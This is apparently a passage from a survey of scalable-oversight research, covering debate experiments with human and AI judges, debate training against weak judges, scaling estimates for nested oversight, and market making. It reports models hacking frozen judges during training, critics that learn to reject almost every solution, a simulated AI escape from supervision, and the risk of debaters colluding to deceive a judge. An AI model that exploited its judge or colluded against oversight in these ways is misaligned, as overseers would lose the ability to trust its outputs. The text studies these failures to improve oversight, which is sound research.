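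Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy, considerably worse.

The researchers then replaced the people with AI judges and told each one to adopt the background and beliefs of a participant. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But in debates they agreed with the people they were imitating only about 66% of the time, so their higher score is weak evidence of how those people would judge. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change, and debate led consultancy by 4 to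 10 percentage points across the two topics.

### Unfamiliar science without a hidden text

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), involved 507 people, each of whom took part only once. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They argued from what the model already knew, with no hidden document to quote, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

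In one debate, the true statement was that a US ban in the 1970s had held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights. The false statement was that the US had paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. One debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the other had to insist that there had been no reliable supersonic airliner to ban.

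The researchers made each debater keep to a broader position, for example that people have or have not managed to build supersonic aircraft, to stop the two debaters from drifting towards the same view in different words. The rule probably also made lying harder, much as having to commit to one false digit did for the liar in the 2018 digit experiment.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, with the consultant arguing for either statement, barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Only the change from debate was statistically significant.

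The size of that gain is uncertain because the 92 people in the debate group happened to start well below chance and ten points behind the consultancy group. Their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance for a group of that size. The changes of mind are stronger evidence that debate moved people mostly towards the truth. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one after the debate, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. Consultancy moved people about equally in both directions, with 16 of 39 switching from wrong to right and 18 of 41 from right to wrong.

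Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, and neither change was significant on its own. Across all 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question before and after it, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about ten points is a better estimate of the gain than sixteen.

Prior beliefs mattered more here than in the COVID-19 study. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with a false view of the broader topic, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with a true one. The first group had much more room to improve, and they were still wrong more often than right after the debate. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

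After consultancy, judges' confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, although their accuracy did not improve. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. Carro and colleagues found that among people who had read debates, those who reported confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. An overseer could accept only confident verdicts, but this would leave most questions undecided. At a threshold of 85, only 28% of verdicts remained, and they were right 75% of the time.

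Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. If a debate about the ban convinced someone that supersonic airliners existed, they should also do better on a question about a crash involving one. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that what people learned carried over, but the result is also compatible with no effect.

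### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. To test voting, they reused existing individual judgments. They formed 72 artificial groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and calculated what each group would have decided. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

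Most of the extra gain from voting is arithmetic, because a majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency the members already have. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and make independent errors, their majority is right 65% of the time. If each has a 47% chance, the majority is right about 46% of the time. A 13-point rise for individuals therefore becomes a 19-point rise for groups without any further improvement in judgment, which matches the results for these groups. Weighting votes by confidence also helped only slightly, with 47 of 72 groups right (65.3%) instead of 45 (62.5%).

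Voting is still useful, because a developer who can afford three judges gets a more reliable verdict, provided the judges are right more often than not. If they share a false belief and are still right less than half the time after the debate, voting makes the verdict less reliable.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After reading the debate, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other participants talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

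### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
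| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's performance from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The study's title can give a misleading impression of these results. The AI judges benefited less than people did, but most of them were far more accurate, probably because they had learned the facts during training. Someone who asked Claude Sonnet 4 would have been right about 85% of the time, while people who judged a debate between two copies of a stronger model were right less than 60% of the time.

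To leave more room for improvement, the researchers told the AI judges to hold a true or a false view of each topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned view. Judges with a false view fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, and those with a true view rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising judges with a false view from 11% to 21% and lowering those with a true view from 92% to 75%. Other models behaved differently. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false view improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate.

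This is hard to interpret because the instructions told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if given good enough reasons. A model that did not change its answer may have judged the arguments weak, or it may just have been keeping to the assigned point of view.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without that requirement, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). Panels of seven with different models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. This fits the theoretical argument that juries work best when their members make different mistakes, but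 the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

### Why the results differ

The main results with human judges are as follows, in percentages of correct answers.

| Study | Where the evidence came from | Comparison | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Full story and quotations | 74.8 (no arguments) | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden story | 74 (consultancy) | 84 |
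| Khan and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden story | 60 (no arguments) | 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources cited by the debaters | 60.0 (consultancy) | 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | The debaters' own knowledge | 48.8 (consultancy) | 57.6 |

Debate helped most when the judge lacked facts that the debaters had. A single accurate quotation can settle a question about a story the judge can't see, and the honest debater has a strong incentive to find it. Arguments add little if the judge already has the story and the best quotations. Experiments with AI judges gave similar results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate without hidden evidence did not consistently beat the judge's own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when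 the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Such a gap can also exist without a hidden text. Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues could see everything the debaters wrote, and still learned from it because they knew so little about the topics. The researchers think debate works better when it supplies missing information than when it has to overturn a belief. Their results for AI judges with false beliefs are consistent with this, though the unclear instructions weaken the evidence.

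The quality of the debaters probably matters too. The 2022 experiments used freelance writers who never spoke to the judge, while the 2023 experiment used practised debaters who answered the judge's questions. But the 2023 experiment also hid the story from the judge, so comparing them can't show which change produced the gain. Within the 2023 study, Michael and colleagues found signs that judges were more accurate in debate, and less accurate in consultancy, with human debaters than with the weaker AI debaters of the time. The theory would predict this, because a skilled liar is more dangerous without a skilled opponent.

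The choice of comparison can make debate look better than it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that people overseeing a model may answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. When the model is a consultant arguing for a randomly assigned side, deferring to it is no more accurate than tossing a coin. In a debate, people can't simply defer to the models because the models disagree. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) also pointed out that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues was too easily swayed by consultants, which widened debate's lead in their experiments with that judge.

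A fairer comparison would let the judge hear both sides but not let the sides respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this setup, called double consultancy, with an AI judge. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder ones, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of debate's advantage over an ordinary consultant therefore came from hearing the case for each answer. Rebuttal added almost nothing on the easier questions and a few points on the harder ones. None of the experiments with human judges described here used a consultancy baseline to separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal.

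### How hard the questions were

The questions were hard for the judges mainly because the experimenters withheld information from them. Anyone with time to read a QuALITY story can answer most questions about it. The COVID-19 claims required more background, but people judged them correctly more than 60% of the time before hearing any arguments.

Carro and colleagues' questions are easier than their subjects suggest. One asks whether a European fusion experiment produced a record 59 megajoules of energy or never sustained a fusion reaction. Most people don't know, but a web search would settle it quickly. In all ten topics, the true position is that scientists have achieved a goal or are making progress towards it, so a debater arguing for the false position often had to deny well-documented events. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, and no specialists checked them.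 They acknowledge that the questions are difficult because the content is unfamiliar, not because they require long chains of reasoning.

Two debaters also have little opportunity to build an obfuscated argument when each has only 300 words and one of them can simply state the disputed fact. In a comment on the theoretical work, Irving said that experiments since the problem was discovered had been too underpowered to detect it. He hoped for more experiments with people and for new question sets designed to provoke such arguments.

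## Debate with a weaker AI model as judge, and debate as training

Training by debate requires a verdict on every practice answer, so researchers often use an AI model as the judge. They choose one weaker than the debaters so that it resembles a person overseeing a more capable AI. An AI judge also lets them run debates on the same questions under many different rules.

Such experiments can show whether stronger models help a judge of limited ability do better, and whether this remains true once training has taught those models what the judge tends to accept. They can't show how people would react, since the debates that helped people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues left most AI judges no more accurate. The judge and the debaters also often come from the same developer and were trained on much the same text, so they may understand each other unusually well and overlook the same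 mistakes.

### Early tests with weak judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended this kind of test from one reading task to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat the judge answering alone. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the text helped more. When everyone had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than they did alone. Debate seems to help only judges that are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them.

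The researchers also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer instead of an assigned one. Judges accepted that answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. For training, catching more wrong answers is probably worth rejecting more right ones, because a model rewarded for its mistakes will learn to repeat them.

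### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lets both models choose what to argue. The proposer writes a solution to a problem, and the critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems come from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic can't help by quoting hidden evidence.

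The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which penalises a judge that accepts every solution. For each label, precision (P) is the share of solutions given the label that deserve it, and recall (R) is the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. The label's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 scores are 75% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 37.5%.

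*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added competition mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution without any speech for or against it.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
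| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

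Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings and made no clear difference on the other two code pairings. Where debate helped, it was mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, though it still rejected about as many correct ones.

The mathematics results depend more on what debate is compared with. Debate clearly beat consultancy on two of the three pairings, but the proposer's speeches had made the judge worse than it was without them. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer and 74.6 after a full debate, so debate only undid the harm of one-sided advocacy.

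A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges that use both labels evenly, so debate might score better just by making the judge less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also led consultancy on plain accuracy, by about 11 points in both logic pairings and 7.6 points in the successful code pairing. They also calculated that the difference in how often the judge said "correct" could explain only about one point of the macro-F1 gain in that code pairing. However, a simpler prompt for the judge cut that gain from 14 points to 7.3, so the size of the improvement depends on details such as the wording of the instructions.

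Two conditions separated the three successful pairings from the two unsuccessful ones in the original experiments. First, the critic had to be better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was when it saw only the answer. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The judges in the successful pairings did so in 78–100% of cases. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. It is hard to say which condition matters more, because there were so few pairings and both conditions failed together.

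The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each outcome. In the successful example, the task was to build a tree, a branching diagram with n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and suggested trying three points and a total of 3, which is impossible because the smallest total for three points is 5, from branches of size 3, 1 and 1. The judge checked this and rejected the program.

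In the unsuccessful example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge's table of checks included a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection. In both examples, the critic reduced a large question to one small claim, as critics are supposed to do under the theory of debate, but only the judge in the successful example checked the claim.

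Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. On code, the stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. This difference arises partly because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues think judges mostly followed the critic despite instructions to check for themselves. If so, a developer could get much of the same benefit by asking the critic directly. A separate judge makes the system more trustworthy only if the judge can detect the critic's errors.

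Rebuttals added almost nothing. On the three successful pairings in the original experiments, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they saw a full debate or only the solution and the first critique. One critique is therefore enough for this use, and takes less compute. But nobody had trained these models to debate, and the critic was free to agree, so the result is weak evidence about rebuttals between models that gain reward only by defeating each other.

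### Letting the models settle their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a cooperative alternative, disagreement resolution. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, exactly one of them right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step that caused their disagreement. After each of up to five turns, either model could switch to the other's answer. The judge then gave a verdict.

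The weak judges were right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% after debate, about what they would have scored by choosing between the two answers at random. They were right 57.0% of the time after hearing two models argue independently, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. In a further comparison with one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn something from opposing arguments that weaker judges can't.

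However, the judge had little to do. The two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and in the cases the researchers counted, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method's accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often the models agreed on the correct answer. Before any discussion, the better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who knew which model that was could have been right slightly more often by taking its answer.

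Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, which makes cooperation a sensible way to get better answers from them. If both models were trying to mislead the judge, their agreement on an answer would not be evidence that it was right.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

The experiments so far compare a few fixed pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, which were invented for chess and turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. If G is the overseer's rating at a particular game and H is its opponent's, the overseer's chance is

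p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. These ratings measure skill at the game rather than general ability, so Engels and colleagues measured how each side's skill rises as models become more capable overall. They did this for debate and three other games: Mafia, in which players look for a hidden traitor; a search for hidden flaws in code; and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape supervision.

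On a set of questions designed to attract false answers, more capable models were better judges of debate but not better debaters. This is encouraging because it means that judges benefit more from general progress than debaters do. In the code game, the side hiding the flaws improved much faster than the side looking for them, largely because stronger models more often produced code that worked.

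The researchers then used these trends to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Using more steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the best arrangement had an estimated success rate of 51.7% with debate and 9–14% with the other games. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

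A safeguard that fails about half the time is not reliable enough to use alone. The estimate is also rough because it extrapolates from short games between existing models. The researchers assume that the two debaters in the debate game really oppose each other, but capable models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### From giving verdicts to training on them

None of the models in these experiments learned from the judge's verdicts. Training on those verdicts puts the judge under more pressure, because a model can try thousands of answers and repeat whatever worked. One danger is judge hacking, in which a model wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

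*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first training experiment to show a clear gain in a judge's accuracy. The researchers trained a small model to debate stories that the judge couldn't see. They rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge was likely to be in that debater's side at the end. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, though no one told the debaters which answers were true. Training consultants produced no such improvement.

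The experimenters in that study assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the study tested whether better debaters help the judge, not whether debate teaches a model to give better answers itself. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the second question without training a model. In their 2026 experiment, one model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The researchers then calculated how accurate the first model would be if it could make several attempts and submit the one the judge scored highest.

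When the judge saw only the solutions, picking the most convincing ones made the answers less accurate on programming problems and formal proofs. Adding a critic largely prevented this. But a critic that could choose its most damaging critiques was not detectably better than one that used ordinary critiques. This was unexpected, because the theory of debate relies on the opponent becoming stronger too. The main comparison used only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that more pressure on the proposer might make a stronger critic worthwhile.

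### Training a generator and a critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, carried out the training itself. They used a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both roles, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, as the judge. The judge was right on about two thirds of the problems when it tried to solve them itself. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Each round of training went as follows:

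1. The generator receives a mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The software asks for eight separate verdicts and records r, the share in the generator's favour.
4. The generator's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, apart from penalties for breaking the rules on format and length. With six favourable verdicts out of eight, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.
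5. The model learns from both rewards, while the judge is frozen, meaning that it never changes.

In the version without a critic, the judge read only the solution. A third version replaced the judge with an automatic check against the true answer. This gave an approximate upper limit, since the other two versions used the true answers only to measure results.

On problems set aside for testing, peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The two-point gain is small and somewhat uncertain. Kenton and colleagues combined four runs with a critic and three without, and acknowledge that their calculation overstates how certain the result is.

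The bigger difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its solutions contained more and more text that served to influence the verdict rather than solve the problem. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 if the verdicts are perfect and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. This correlation fell steadily without a critic. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the generator kept most of its accuracy.

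Without the true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and would have to guess when to stop training. Stopping too late would undo much of the progress, but the critic makes that loss far smaller. Training with the critic takes longer, partly because half of each batch teaches the model to criticise instead of to solve problems.

The rewards also overrode the models' instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but it soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, since correct solutions won more often. They describe this as a fairly mild test, and training might have more trouble removing a tendency to mislead that came from an earlier stage of training. The researchers also told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, but late in training it rarely conceded anything, because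 agreeing with the generator lowered its reward.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and eventually won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe whoever had written more. Because it rejected nearly every solution, its verdicts no longer distinguished good solutions from bad ones, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

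A word limit makes it harder to exploit the judge but also harder to explain a subtle mistake. The kind of error a human overseer would most want to know about may take more than 150 words to describe. Even within the limits, the critics mixed real objections with quibbles about the problem's wording, and sometimes relied on emphatic language.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side as strongly as possible. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers use only the generator's first answer after training and discard everything else. On this view, the contest only has to teach the generator to be right. Debate was originally proposed in the hope that both sides would argue honestly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that the critic's behaviour does not inspire confidence,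 and list it among the main problems to solve.

The judge may also be too insensitive to good arguments. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether the critic had to attack the solution or defend it. The critic improved only slowly. When the reward depended on the critic's own verdict instead, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. It could identify correct solutions more easily than it could persuade the judge, which fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a correct objection is useless if the judge doesn't check it.

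### Weaker judges and extra rounds

Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The generator then learned to exploit it sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With both, training with the weakened judge produced a generator nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critic alone. The reply made no difference with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore be worth adding during training when the judge can't solve the problems itself. The researchers treat the improvement as tentative because the replies contained a good deal of shouting and accusation.

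*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that, among judges from the same family of models, weaker ones tended to be hacked sooner. However, a stronger judge only delays hacking. In another of the paper's experiments, models trained themselves on their own verdicts. The judge accepted more and more solutions while accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other families accepted many of the same errors, so adding more judges offers only limited protection.

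### Why another experiment found more hacking

Another team trained debaters in much the same way in 2026, with less reassuring results. The generator became more accurate, and when the judge was weak, it improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge became much less reliable during training, because the critic learned to harshly condemn nearly every solution and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

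A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because in this kind of training the update depends on how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. The generator can keep learning until that difference in reward disappears.

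Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems used. The other team's model could already solve most of its easier dataset before training, and its solutions were easy to judge. Kenton and colleagues think this led the team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their own problem set left room to improve at both solving and criticising. Another explanation is that a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can gain reward only by persuading the judge to reject good work. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and strictly limited the length of critiques.

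The other team blamed the rules, because the critic gained from every rejection and always had the last word. They expected the same problem with other models and tasks. The early trials by Kenton and colleagues support this view, since the critic there also dominated until word limits stopped it. The two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both found that debate can teach a model to solve problems better, and that an unrestricted critic learns to exploit the judge.

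Researchers disagree more clearly about how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the generator. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary, untrained critic provided nearly all the benefit. Arcadia's method may have missed some of the danger, because it chose among solutions to one problem at a time, so no model could learn a trick that works on every problem. Training can teach such tricks. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their problems, the model's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did.

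### From mathematics to questions without clear answers

All these training experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could check. Mathematics is convenient for measuring judge hacking, but developers don't need a judge there because they can train on the true answers. They need one for tasks such as open-ended research or balancing conflicting values, where a persuasive mistake may be much harder to tell from sound reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that debate training keeps a judge reliable on such tasks.

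The mathematics experiments also lose much of debate's theoretical advantage, which comes from reducing a dispute to one small step. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, not whether the reasoning is sound. If the critic finds a mistake in the solution, the answer might still be correct, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out.

If the approach does carry over, the judge may not be a person. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to reward the next, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in time. The weaker model would then be the real judge rather than a stand-in for a person, and these experiments would resemble the intended use quite closely. People would design the rules of the debate, audit samples of the results and change the rules when something went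 wrong. However, they would have to notice the problem first, and the researchers in these experiments noticed problems because they had the answers.

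## How market making works

Market making rewards a model, the market maker, for predicting what a judge will come to believe, rather than for winning the judge over, as in debate. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) treats the method as a variant of debate in which the debater, called the trader, tries to change the judge's belief as much as possible, in either direction.

### The procedure for a yes-or-no question

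The simplest version in *AI safety via market making* deals with yes-or-no questions. Training on one question goes as follows:

1. The market maker reads the question and any arguments so far. It states p_t, the probability of "yes" that it expects the person to settle on at the end.
2. The trader reads the same text and adds one argument. It may also query the market maker, so it can try out different arguments before choosing one.
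3. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing or they reach a fixed number of rounds.
4. The person reads the question and all the arguments, and gives a final probability, p*.
5. The developers compute a loss for each model at every step and update both models to reduce it.

A loss is a penalty, so lower is better. The market maker's loss at step t is

L_M(t) = −p* log p_t − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t),

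which is smallest when the prediction p_t equals the person's final belief p*. The trader's loss is

L_T(t) = −|p_{t+1} − p_t|.

Because of the minus sign, the trader does better the further its argument moves the next prediction up or down. After the last argument there is no next prediction, so the developers can use p* in its place or run the market maker once more.

The person judges each training question only once, but has to read every argument first. After training, the market maker answers new questions without any arguments or human input.

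The proposal doesn't specify when predictions count as having stopped changing. In a version without a human, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (*From Competition to Coordination*, 2025) stopped the process when the last three predictions lay within 0.2 of one another, or after ten predictions.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether an old bridge is safe for lorries. The market maker first predicts that the person will end up 30% confident that it is. The trader then adds three arguments. The person reads them all and reports being 56% confident.

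| What the market maker has read | Prediction | Market maker's loss | Trader's reward for the next argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| A recent inspection found no cracks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| The inspectors did not examine the foundations | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Photographs from a dry summer show part of the foundations intact | 0.56 | 0.69 | – |

With natural logarithms, the first loss is −0.56 log 0.30 − 0.44 log 0.70, or about 0.83. The last is −0.56 log 0.56 − 0.44 log 0.44, or about 0.69. The loss can't go lower on this question because the person remains unsure. Training can remove only the excess above this minimum, which is about 0.15 for the first prediction.

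The developers compare every prediction with the same final belief, including the prediction the market maker made before it saw any arguments. Over many questions, the market maker learns to anticipate the arguments. Once fully trained, it would predict 0.56 from the question alone, because it would already have accounted for the inspection, the gap in the inspection and the photographs. The trader's task is to change the prediction, and the same three arguments would no longer do so, which is why the trader is of little use after training.

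The market maker predicts the person's final belief, not what they would think at that moment. A misleading argument might convince the person for a while, but a good market maker won't change its prediction if it expects a later argument to show why the first was misleading.

### The analogy with prediction markets

Hubinger arrived at the procedure by thinking about prediction markets, in which people buy and sell shares that pay $1 if some event happens. If a "yes" share costs $0.30, the market in effect gives the event a 30% chance. Suppose someone with $100 to spend can influence the event. She buys 333 "yes" shares and then raises the chance to 70%. Her shares are now worth $233 on average, so she makes $133. She could instead buy "no" shares at $0.70 each and lower the chance to 10%, which would earn her about $29.

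In general, if the price is p and she can change the probability to q, her expected profit per dollar is (q − p)/p when q is above p and (p − q)/(1 − p) when q is below p. In each direction, she earns more the further she moves the probability from the price. If many people could do this and the price still doesn't move, the price must already reflect the most that any of them could achieve. It is then the probability the event would have after all these attempts to influence it, even if nobody has made them yet.

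In market making, the "event" is the person coming to believe that the answer is yes, and arguments are the means of influencing it. A stable prediction should therefore match what the person would believe after hearing all the arguments that could change their mind. The trader's loss is a simplified form of the market profit that rewards the trader equally for moving the prediction up or down by a given amount.

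### Why the trader must not plan ahead

The procedure works as intended only if the trader has per-step myopia, meaning it tries to maximise the movement from its current argument and ignores what it could earn later. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had earlier proposed a scheme with the same problem, called "How to buy a truth from a liar", in which the buyer pays a liar whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano eventually concluded that it wouldn't work, because a liar who planned ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more money.

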